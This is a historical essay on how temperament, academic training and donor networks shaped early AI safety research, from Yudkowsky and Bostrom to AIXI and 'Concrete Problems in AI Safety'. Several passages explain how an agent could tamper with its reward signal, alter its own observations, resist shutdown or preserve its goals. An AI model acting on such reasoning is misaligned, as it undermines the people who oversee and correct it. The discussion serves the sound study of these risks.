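A supporter of the temperament explanation could argue that Yudkowsky's character made it likely that the first institute, which he started, would do abstract, very ambitious research directed at proof. On this view, he taught himself, so no supervisor could tell him which problems were respectable. He distrusted authority, so the lack of interest from most AI researchers didn't discourage him. He was ambitious enough to take on the whole future of intelligent life. He also demanded certainty, so he wanted proof that an AI would be safe and had little patience for partial measures.

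Plenty of evidence shows that he taught himself. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008) he recalled writing off academic AI as "a sick, dead field" and reading cognitive psychology, neuroanatomy and evolutionary biology to learn how minds work. But this independence at first led him away from mathematical research. He had seen AI projects fail because their designers insisted on simple, elegant equations, and he concluded that no such equation would capture real intelligence. By 2000 he allowed one exception, Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. He blamed his mistaken rejection of equations on having read too few AI books, and the wrong ones. A university course might have brought him to mathematics sooner.

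His distrust of authority is also well documented, but in the 1990s it worked against safety because the authorities he distrusted were the people who warned of technology's risks. In *The Plan to Singularity* he advised supporters to resist any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed, moving the work to Australia or even China if necessary. He recalled that any step towards caution felt like joining the pompous people who took the middle position in every argument about technology. After 2002 the same disposition helped him ignore AI researchers who thought his new worries were silly. If distrust of authority can explain both his rush to build AI and his decision to stop, it can't explain why he changed his mind.

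Ambition is the most constant of the four. In the 1998 post Yudkowsky recalled reading a passage by Vinge and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In 1996 he announced his web pages as being, in his humble opinion, of interest to all humans on the planet. He remained as ambitious after he became worried about safety, writing in the 2004 message to SL4 that he was planning to prevent the solar system from being turned into paperclips. He also still wanted to build an AI. According to Timelines, he told the list in April 2003 that the Institute needed extremely bright programmers.

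Yudkowsky's demand for certainty is harder to attribute to temperament. He has said that in 2000 he was a perfectionist who could not leave a small hole in a theory that otherwise seemed complete. Yet he was prepared to build a superintelligence on his best guess, using terms he had not defined. He later admitted that he had high standards for refuting other people and much lower ones for his own position. By his account, he began to demand proof of safety after he realised in late 2002 what his design would have done. The demand was at least partly a lesson from that experience, so citing it as the disposition that led him to that realisation would be circular.

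### The same person in 1997 and 2003

The main problem with the temperament explanation is that Yudkowsky reached opposite conclusions within about six years. In 1997 he thought people should build a superintelligence as fast as possible, because it would know what was right. By 2003 he thought almost any superintelligence would destroy everything people value unless its designers understood exactly what they were doing. His lasting dispositions were much the same in both years, so they cannot explain the change by themselves. The obvious candidates are the arguments he had considered and the concepts he had available.

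Temperament may have determined which arguments influenced Yudkowsky. He partly agrees, and wrote that his personality had determined which parts of Pournelle's teaching he absorbed. Pournelle often warned that an astronaut who seals a pressure suit carelessly will die, but as a boy Yudkowsky mainly took hope from the book. Perfectionism might likewise explain why, in 2000, he pursued a small doubt that others would have ignored.

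This reply has to explain why Bostrom's objection failed in 1998, when Yudkowsky was presumably just as much of a perfectionist. There are two possible answers, which could both be true. One is that Bostrom attacked Yudkowsky's premise from outside, while the later doubt arose within Yudkowsky's own reasoning, when he saw that his plan would create the very conflict it was supposed to make unnecessary. The other is that by 2000 he had a patron whose life was at stake and whose money he was spending. The first explanation is internalist and the second externalist, though the second appeals to a relationship and has little to do with temperament.

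Temperament may better explain Yudkowsky's persistence. Between 1996 and 2003 he changed his mind about whether superintelligence would be moral, whether intelligence could be described mathematically and whether to develop AI in the open, but he kept working on superintelligence throughout. Many people would have changed occupation after such a large mistake. Circumstances also encouraged him to continue. He had helped to found an institute, and he acknowledged that people instinctively preserve positions they have defended in public. But he had vowed to spend his life on the singularity four years before the institute existed.

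Temperament may also help explain the scale of the problem Yudkowsky set himself. He asked how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe once and for all, and he expected to help build it. Someone newly worried about AI in 2002 could instead have studied the failures of existing programs or campaigned for regulation. Yudkowsky had essentially kept his 1996 project and added the requirement that the AI be safe. This all-or-nothing approach carried over into the Singularity Institute's agenda, though nothing obvious in the subject required it of a handful of people with very little money.

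The standard of proof has a stronger defence on its merits. If a mistake would kill everyone, there is no second attempt, so rules that work in ordinary engineering may be too lax. Yudkowsky also stressed that even the most careful project in the world offers no protection if it is not careful enough.

Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, disagreed in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought people trying to make AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety work to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on finishing it beforehand would lose the race.

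Invented numbers help show where Yudkowsky differed from people who wanted to press on. Suppose a group that hurries will finish first and has a 50% chance of producing a safe machine. If it waits for proof, it has only a 30% chance of finishing first. Its own machine would then have a 95% chance of being safe, and a rival's would have a 10% chance. Waiting gives an overall chance of safety of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 36%, so the group should hurry. If its hurried attempt had only a 15% chance of being safe, it should wait. Yudkowsky answered that safe designs are a tiny target among all possible designs, which amounts to saying that the hurried attempt has almost no chance of being safe.

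This is a disagreement about facts, and someone could reach such an estimate by argument alone. But in 2002 nobody had much evidence about how safe a hurried design would be, so a person who had just discovered that his own cleverest plan was fatal would understandably choose a very low number. Recent experience is probably as important here as temperament, and the two are hard to separate.

### Responses to Vinge

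Several people who thought about AI before 2000 had read Vinge, which allows a rough comparison. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He then raises the safety problem, asking whether this is avoidable and, if it isn't, whether people can guide events so as to survive. Yudkowsky quoted the prediction in his 1999 FAQ but left out the questions. One shortened quotation proves little, but it is the sort of selective reading that he later described in himself, and unlike the childhood memories, it is on record.

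Wei Dai read Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* in 1994, as a first-year college student, and became worried about a future AI takeover. He says he expected plenty of smarter people to work on the problem, so he went into applied cryptography, which he saw as a way to strengthen people's defences. Yudkowsky read a short passage in a collection of Vinge's stories, apparently in 1996, and wanted to bring the singularity closer. Vinge, as a professor, was better placed than either of them to start a research field, but as far as Wei Dai knows, Vinge never joined the early mailing lists or had any contact with people working on AI safety.

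The comparison isn't clean enough to attribute these differences to character, with one reader cautious, another headstrong and Vinge detached. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai read different works, and a novel can make a hostile superintelligence vivid in a way that a paragraph about the limits of prediction does not. They were also at different stages of their education, and Vinge already had two careers. Wei Dai's explanation for his choice also depends on his belief that someone more capable would do the work. If he had known how few people would, he might have started much earlier with the same temperament. He gave this explanation some thirty years later, so it deserves the same caution as Yudkowsky's essays.

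The comparison shows that reading Vinge was not enough to make someone want to work on AI safety. It also shows how much the order of events could depend on individuals. Wei Dai was worried two years before Yudkowsky had heard of the intelligence explosion, and Bostrom had the main objection to Yudkowsky's optimism by 1998, but Yudkowsky helped found an institute in 2000, before he had fully accepted that objection. Yudkowsky recognized the selection effect in such stories, writing that if he had gone down a real dead end, his readers would probably never have heard of him. Other teenagers may have read the same passage, made the same vow and never changed their minds, or lost interest by the following summer. They would not have written memoirs about founding a field, and without their accounts nobody can say how often a temperament like Yudkowsky's leads to work on AI safety.

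## What philosophers, economists and computer scientists each saw in the problem

The people who worried about AI before 2016 had studied different subjects and described the danger differently. Training in a discipline gives people standards of proof and a stock of what Kuhn called exemplars, solved problems that students learn to imitate when they meet a new one. An economist who hears that machines may soon improve themselves can turn to models of economic growth. A theoretical computer scientist will probably look for a definition precise enough to support a theorem. Fields also differ over what counts as finished work. An experimenter wants a measurement, while a philosopher may be satisfied with a general claim that survives every counterexample anyone can think of.

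The influence of training is easier to test than that of temperament because people acquire training at a known time, share it with others who studied the same subject, and can add to it later. If training shaped the agenda, people from the same field should state the problem in similar ways even when their temperaments are very different. The main complication is that people choose what to study, so an interest in AI may have led someone to a degree rather than resulted from it.

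### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom completed a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2000. He wrote about anthropic reasoning, the study of how to draw conclusions from evidence when we can only observe what is compatible with our existence. For example, everyone lives on a planet that supports life, but this doesn't show that most planets do. Such reasoning requires considering all the observers who might have existed.

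Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, took a similarly wide view of minds. He asked readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours and an AI could be very far from both. He then proposed two general theses about such minds.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is does not settle what it ultimately wants. At least in theory, a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also stressed that the thesis concerns what is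 possible. It does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy.

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claimed that some means are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is one, because an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists. Keeping its present goals is another, because a later version of the agent with different goals would not work towards the old ones. Here too he allowed exceptions, since an agent might change its goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or simplify a goal that took up too much storage.

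Bostrom's training is most obvious in how he defended the orthogonality thesis. An opponent could argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truths and be motivated by them to be good. David Hume held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, which would answer the objection, but Bostrom did not want to depend on a disputed theory. He pointed out that the thesis could still be true if the machine had other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, if high intelligence did not bring such beliefs, or if the machine worked without anything resembling human beliefs and desires. He also borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future suffering except suffering on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning. Bostrom's 2012 argument did not depend on examples of people, unlike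 his 1998 reply to Yudkowsky, which observed that some clever people are wicked.

People without Bostrom's training in philosophy reached similar conclusions. Bostrom credited the idea behind instrumental convergence to Omohundro, who has a doctorate in physics and worked as a computer scientist. Omohundro had written of AI "drives", a word Bostrom disliked because it suggests an inner urge. Bostrom noted that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would call that a drive. In 2007 Legg and his supervisor, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which also leaves the goals unspecified. Yudkowsky had come to much the same view by late 2002. The idea was clearly not confined to philosophy, though some of these people knew one another's work, so these were not independent discoveries.

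Philosophical training had more effect on the form of the claims. Bostrom named them, separated them and stated their exceptions, so people could dispute them without first accepting a theory of how AI would develop. Their generality also limited their usefulness, because an engineer who knows that almost any goal is possible still doesn't know which goals a particular method of building AI is likely to produce.

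### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Neither thesis predicts how fast an AI could become powerful or whether it would have rivals. Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, debated this in 2008. Because they addressed the same question for the same readers, their debate is the closest thing to a direct test of whether differences in training drove disagreement.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that can improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this might work. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s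 he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson did expect enormous change. He thought growth had sped up sharply three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that another such jump might make the world economy grow 100 to 1,000 times faster within the next century. But he expected the change to take several years, which was gradual by Yudkowsky's standards, and to involve the whole economy, with firms copying and trading improvements.

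Yudkowsky expected one AI to get far ahead of everyone else, probably within weeks or hours. He argued that all past progress had left its own source largely unchanged. Brains did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and the people who invented science did not rewrite their brains. An AI that improved its own program would be improving the thing that made the improvements. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where a small change in the average number of neutrons each neutron releases has a large effect. If the average is 0.9994, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.0006, the reaction grows to about 400 times its original size.

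By December they had narrowed the dispute to what makes a mind capable. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or exchange. One project might get far ahead if AI improves through a few deep insights into architecture, but not if it improves mainly by gaining content, which developers can share. Hanson estimated that even twenty insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply that power only about a million times. He put the world's population at roughly ten billion, so an AI starting at the level of one person would need about 34 doublings to match everyone combined.

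Yudkowsky thought biology supported the importance of a mind's architecture. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. He also thought that evolution had produced the human brain by a very poor method, leaving many flaws that a designer could correct. Hanson replied that these flaws show that better designs exist, but not that anyone will find many of them quickly.

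Both men thought Hanson's background in economics contributed to their disagreement. Yudkowsky complained of a "distinctly economic zeitgeist", in which AIs were black boxes much like people, only cheaper and more numerous. Hanson answered that critics normally accuse economists of assuming too little humanity, and that most economic models are so simple that one can't tell whether the agents in them are people or AIs. He trusted ideas about growth that thousands of researchers had tested over decades, and considered Yudkowsky's theory new and untested. Yudkowsky preferred to work out how a system would behave from its parts. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates by knowing that it has killed other people, or by knowing what it does to nerves and muscles. Knowing the mechanism is more useful when nothing quite like the present case has happened before.

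Economics probably influenced Hanson most in how he expected AIs to treat people. He said most economists would reject Yudkowsky's view of cooperation, because selfish creatures can cooperate well enough through property rights and similar institutions. He argued that AIs would need such institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and so would hesitate to undermine them by robbing humans. Yudkowsky replied that a group of AIs could easily coordinate to cut slow and defenceless humans out of the system.

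Their remedies followed from these expectations about the speed and concentration of progress, which helped determine how much priority each man gave to specifying an AI's values. If one AI will soon be more powerful than everyone else combined, its goals are the most important thing about it. Yudkowsky therefore asked, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), for a guarantee that an AI's values would survive a billion changes to its own program. Hanson suggested that developers might insure against the harm their machines could do, and he favoured shared standards and leaks of information that would stop one competitor from getting far ahead. He also warned that many people would regard a plan to build a world-dominating AI as an act of war, however kind its intended values.

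But Hanson also knew professional AI research at first hand. The biography on George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years at Lockheed and NASA. BenBella Books' *Robin Hanson* adds that he worked on Bayesian statistics in those years and received his doctorate in social science in 1998. He drew on that experience when arguing against Yudkowsky, saying he had seen "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts". Since 1988 he had also been developing prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He was thinking like an economist about ten years before he had the degree, so his interests may explain both his training and his views on AI.

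Other people's opinions weaken the connection further, since an economist didn't necessarily expect gradual growth and some people outside economics did. James Miller, an economist who wrote a guest post for the debate, later published *Singularity Rising* (2012), which took a sudden intelligence explosion seriously. Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, became a leading advocate of the gradual view. In a 2018 essay he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

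Hanson's and Yudkowsky's training seems to explain where each looked for evidence and which of the other's assumptions he found odd, but it explains their conclusions less well. They disagreed about how much of intelligence comes from a few deep insights, and in 2008 neither economic history nor evolutionary biology could settle that.

### AIXI and reinforcement learning

Legg's training led him to a mathematical definition of intelligence. In the 1990s he wrote a master's thesis on a theory of prediction by Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who proposed weighing every possible explanation of the data by its simplicity. Hutter extended this theory from prediction to action in 2000, and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI. Legg then wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter at a research institute in Switzerland.

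AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent acts, observes the result and receives a number as its reward. It starts without knowing what kind of world it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. Legg and Hutter scored any policy, meaning a rule for what to do after any series of observations, as follows:

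score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the policy, and the sum covers every computable environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, with rewards scaled so that the total is finite. AIXI is the agent whose policy has the highest score.

Suppose that two environments fit everything an agent has observed, and that their shortest programs are 10 and 13 bits long. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the simpler one counts eight times as much. One action would earn a reward of 1 only in the simpler environment, and a second would earn 10 only in the more complex one. The first action scores 1/1,024, or 8/8,192, and the second scores 10/8,192, so the agent chooses the second. No real computer could run AIXI, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. Hutter meant AIXI as a standard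 for judging practical systems.

By definition, AIXI maximises the reward signal it receives, whatever its operators meant to encourage, so it could have reason to tamper with that signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent earns a reward of 1 on 80 of every 100 steps by doing its job properly. If it could seize control of the signal in ten steps and then reward itself on every step, it would earn 90 over the first 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the totals would be 800 and 990, so tampering becomes more attractive as the agent looks further ahead.

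In 2011 the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that an AIXI-like agent seeking reward would use the box, as would agents seeking to reach a fixed goal or predict their observations correctly. An agent seeking knowledge would not, because it would learn nothing from observations it had made up. Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's doctoral students, later worked on agents that receive a corrupted reward signal.

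Reinforcement learning also offered a practical way to think about interruption. In 2016, Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, described a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or do more valuable work outside. When it rains, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it in. Suppose the reward is 6 for sorting and 10 for outdoor work, but people interrupt the outdoor work half the time, reducing its reward to zero. The robot will average 5 outside, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

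Orseau and Armstrong proved that a common learning method, Q-learning, already avoids this mistake. It estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will act as well as it can afterwards, so forced interruptions do not lower the estimate. They also showed how to correct another method, Sarsa, which learns from what the agent actually did next, including what people made it do.

Researchers at MIRI approached the same problem through utility, the number an ideal agent assigns to an outcome. As Burden et al. explain, Soares and colleagues considered an AI with a shut-down button. If the AI assigns too little utility to shut-down, it will resist, and if it assigns too much, it will try to make people press the button. If it is exactly indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks. Bostrom had inferred the danger of resistance from a general argument about goals. Philosophers,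 decision theorists and reinforcement learning researchers had all found a similar problem, but Orseau and Armstrong showed that a working algorithm solved a limited version of it. Their result concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted, and does not show that people could keep control of a much more intelligent machine.

AIXI hides other problems. It receives observations from the world and sends back actions, but the computation that chooses those actions takes place outside the world, so AIXI cannot properly represent the possibility that something in the world will damage or rewrite that computation. AIXI considers only computable environments, and since no computer can run AIXI, none of those environments can contain another AIXI. The puzzle of cooperating with an exact copy therefore hardly arises. AIXI also receives its reward as a number, which leaves out the work of deciding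 what people want. And because its computing power is unlimited, it never learns the wrong behavior from too little training, as a real system can.

Hutter's students examined some of these weaknesses. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity. In a contrived language, the simplest theory might be that the agent will never receive any reward again if it changes what it is doing. The agent would then keep doing the same thing as long as it earned some reward, and would never find out that the theory was false. Training in a formal theory thus made people better at finding its faults as well as more willing to use it.

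### Hassabis's route through games and neuroscience

Legg's co-founder Hassabis came to AI through games. According to the Royal Society, he programmed *Theme Park*, a game about running an amusement park, when he was 17. UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine* describes him reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* at Cambridge in 1994 and deciding that formal logic could not be enough to build intelligence. He later founded a games company, Elixir Studios. According to Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) of a recent biography, it failed because his ideas went beyond what computers could do.

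For his later doctorate, Hassabis studied memory and imagination. Digitopoly reports that he found he preferred modelling intelligence to measuring how people display it. According to the publisher's description of Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis added the doctorate to his computer science training in order to pursue artificial general intelligence.

Games influenced DeepMind's methods, particularly by advancing reinforcement learning, Mallaby says in UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine* transcript. DeepMind became famous for agents that learned to play them. The effect of games on Hassabis's ideas about safety is harder to find. He was a chess champion, but he seems to have thought mostly about who would build the machine, not about game theory or decision theory. A *Book review* on LessWrong quotes Mallaby's statement that Hassabis "was never part of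 the Singularity crowd" but believed that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists working together in seclusion, which Mallaby compares with the Manhattan Project and the space station in the science fiction novel *Ender's Game*.

TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that Hassabis met Legg at a lecture on AI safety, and that the terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google included a ban on weapons work and an independent committee to oversee the most advanced AI. These terms are a manager's answers to the problem, and they owe more to Hassabis's experience of running companies, and perhaps to his reading, than to what he had learned about the brain.

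### From ideal agents to trained systems

Christiano, Amodei and Olah focused on systems that learn from data, though they had studied different subjects. Christiano earned his doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. One of the field's best-known ideas is that a weak but honest checker can sometimes verify the claims of a much more powerful machine by asking it the right questions. Christiano's later proposals have a similar form. He asked how a person, perhaps with help from other AI systems, could judge work too difficult to judge alone.

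Amodei trained in physics and biology, and his website, *Dario Amodei*, lists a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and a research post at Stanford's medical school. The Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* records that his thesis on neural circuits won a prize in 2011, before he worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI. A person who measures living neurons is used to systems that nobody designed or fully understands. Much later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei called AI models "inherently statistical systems" and said developers grow them more than they build them.

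The comparison with biology came naturally to Dario Amodei, who had taken up the subject for personal reasons. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, he began studying the retina while still grieving for his father, whose illness became more treatable a few years after his death. His studies then gave him ways of thinking about AI.

Olah left university without a degree, taught himself about neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units that adjust as they learn) and became known for explaining them clearly. At Google he worked on ways to show what the parts of a trained network respond to. He later compared this research to looking at cells through a microscope.

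In June 2016 Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three other researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system, and illustrated five research problems with a cleaning robot.

| Problem | What might go wrong with the robot | Earlier work on a similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | Bostrom's paperclip machine |
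| Reward hacking | It earns its reward by covering up a mess or by switching off its own camera | Ring and Orseau's delusion box |
| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask a person about every object, so it throws away somebody's phone | Research on learning from a few labelled examples |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket | Reinforcement learning in which some mistakes are costly |
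| Distributional shift | It learns to clean offices and then behaves dangerously in a factory | Statistical research on data that differ from the training data |

Side effects and reward hacking arise because the designer has given the robot the wrong objective. Oversight is difficult when the designer can recognise good work but cannot check it often enough in practice. Exploration and distributional shift can cause problems even when the objective is correct, because the robot has not learned enough or has learned in conditions that differ from those it now faces.

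As the last column shows, little on the list was entirely new. Amodei and his co-authors combined two older worries about powerful agents with several subjects that machine learning researchers already studied, and suggested experiments for each. They wrote that one could discuss accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios. A student could therefore work on side effects without believing in an intelligence explosion, and publish the results at an ordinary machine learning conference.

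The new form also changed which problems were included. A person can replace the vase and retrain the robot, so the example does not convey Yudkowsky's fear that people would be unable to recover from the first serious mistake. It also leaves out a machine that understands its operators' intentions and works against them. But the new form included failures that the more abstract approaches had neglected, especially those of a system that performs well in training and badly elsewhere.

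### People whom training fails to predict

These comparisons overstate the influence of training, because it is easy to choose one memorable person from each field. Bostrom's fellow philosopher John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2014 and argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, so there was no reason to fear they would want to harm anyone. Bostrom had already suggested that a machine could pursue a goal without anything like human beliefs and desires. Both men used standard philosophical skills and reached opposite conclusions.

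Computer scientists disagreed just as sharply. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped direct the institute where Legg wrote his thesis, was much less worried about superhuman machines than Legg. Andrew Ng and Amodei worked on the same systems at Baidu, where Ng led AI research, but they differed about the danger. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the following year Amodei published his list of safety problems.

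Olah and Yudkowsky were both largely self-taught, but Yudkowsky came to want proofs about machines that did not yet exist, while Olah examined the insides of existing ones. The absence of a university education therefore cannot explain why the Singularity Institute favoured abstract mathematics. Leike, by contrast, had worked on software verification before he joined Hutter, using mathematical proof to check that programs behave correctly. That background seems well suited to proving that an AI is safe, but he became better known for training AI systems with human feedback.

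Some people were already interested in advanced AI when they chose their training. Christiano was writing about AI on LessWrong several years before he finished his doctorate, and Everitt called his thesis *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*. They, like Hassabis, chose a field that suited what they already wanted to do, though their training could still have influenced how they stated the problem.

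A comparison between Legg and Amodei is also partly a comparison between two periods. Burden et al. describe how neural networks improved dramatically from 2012 and gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like. Legg finished his thesis in 2008, when there was little to experiment on, while Amodei moved into AI after the improvement had begun.

Christiano worked with MIRI on mathematical logic in 2013 and helped to write "Concrete Problems" three years later. Leike was proving theorems about AIXI in 2015. In 2017 the two published a paper with Legg, Amodei and two others on teaching an agent from people's choices between short clips of its behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers had trained in computational theory, mathematics and biophysics, but once they had systems that could learn from people,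 they could work on the same experiment.

Better systems do not explain everything either. In September 2016, three months after "Concrete Problems" appeared, MIRI published "Logical Induction", a mathematical theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Its researchers had seen the same advances in machine learning as everyone else. Their mathematical training may have kept them working on the older approach, but so may their employer, their donors and the people they talked to every day.

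## Mailing lists, money and recruitment

The network around the founders could have shaped the agenda by spreading ideas, supplying money or selecting who joined. Each would leave different evidence. If ideas spread through the network, people should take up a problem after meeting someone who already worked on it. If donors steered the research, it should change when they ask for something different. If the network selected people, those who joined should differ from those who heard the same arguments and stayed away.

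### Who met on the lists

Nobody needed a degree to write to the Extropians list, so Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Wei Dai could argue there before any institution employed them to work on AI safety. Wei Dai's messages show how people moved from that list to other forums. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he started a thread there in September 1997 about a probability puzzle involving copies. On 15 January 1998 he used the list to announce everything-list, a new mailing list for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist. He introduced two papers on decision theory to everything-list on 17 April 2002, and on 3 May he started his first thread on SL4, about the stability of an AI's highest goal. In March 2010 he wrote to everything-list about its connection with the people who discussed the singularity, and introduced its members to LessWrong.

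These dates are evidence against the idea that Wei Dai picked up decision theory from Yudkowsky's circle on SL4. They don't rule out influence altogether, because the timeline mostly covers threads he started and would leave out anything he read without posting. He and Yudkowsky had also both been on the Extropians list for years.

According to a biography, *Shane Legg*, Legg worked at WebMind, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, before he studied under Hutter. According to another version of the biography, he also won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian namesake. By 2008 he was commenting on Yudkowsky's posts at Overcoming Bias.

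Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, came to the subject as a reader and became one of its main donors. In a conversation published by GiveWell (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he said the Singularity Institute's most important contribution by far was to point out the problem of Friendly AI, which he had first heard of from the Institute. He also quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right.

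The worry about superhuman AI clearly spread through these contacts, but the Institute's agenda spread less reliably. Legg went on to build learning systems. Hanson shared forums with Yudkowsky for more than ten years, and the two still disagreed after debating again at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, as they record in their book.

### Early donors and DeepMind

Brian Atkins funded the Singularity Institute at first, and it stayed very small for several years. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a fundraising drive in 2004 brought in $35,000 over three months. The Institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley early the next year and gained a much richer supporter in Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. In February 2006 it completed a $200,000 drive in which Thiel matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. It planned to spend the money on staff, another research fellow and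 the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford.

It is unclear whether Thiel meant his money to support the Institute's research. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that he had found no statement in which Thiel endorsed its specific views. After watching Thiel speak at the Summits, Karnofsky thought he wanted innovation in general to go faster, which fits poorly with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Thiel may have been supporting the Summit, or ambitious technology generally.

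The Summit had a larger effect on AI than on the Institute's own agenda. Legg met Hassabis in 2009 while working as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Few investors would have backed a company with no product that aimed to build general intelligence. Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel around the time of the 2010 Summit. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with influencing Thiel's early investments in AI and inspiring one of DeepMind's founders.

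Hassabis made good use of the introduction. Business Insider, relaying a report in the *New York Times*, says he spent a year preparing for a party at Thiel's home. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked to him about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which players usually value equally. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million. Tallinn had a smaller part than people sometimes suppose. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he missed the first investment round and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

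Thiel supported both an institute that would soon concentrate on mathematical theory and a company that taught programs to play games. If he had been choosing the problems, their research would probably have been more alike. His money and Yudkowsky's introduction affected which groups could work on a large scale, but the people who ran them decided what to work on.

### What donors asked for

In 2011 Tallinn told Karnofsky that he would like to see "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if its behaviour departed from expected norms. Tripwires did not become a main subject at the Institute. When Tallinn explained why it was hard to rule out harmful side effects in a system that could rewrite its own code, he cited the need for a "reflectively consistent decision theory" and added that the Institute was working on one. On decision theory, at least, he had accepted an argument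 the Institute was already making.

Amodei joined the same call, several years before he worked on AI. Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the comparison assumed too much knowledge, because there might be no bomb, or the steps that seemed likely to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky suggested that the Institute test itself by producing something commercially useful, such as speech recognition software. Tallinn answered that someone with a terminal disease looks for a cure and does not ask for saleable by-products.

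Karnofsky had already written on the GiveWell blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a good use of donors' money, and on 11 May 2012 he explained why on LessWrong. He argued that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience had checked a proof that an AI was Friendly, there would still be a more than 90% chance that switching it on would end badly. He quoted Wei Dai, who had seen cryptographers prove a system secure and then discover that the proof was wrong, or that they had defined security wrongly.

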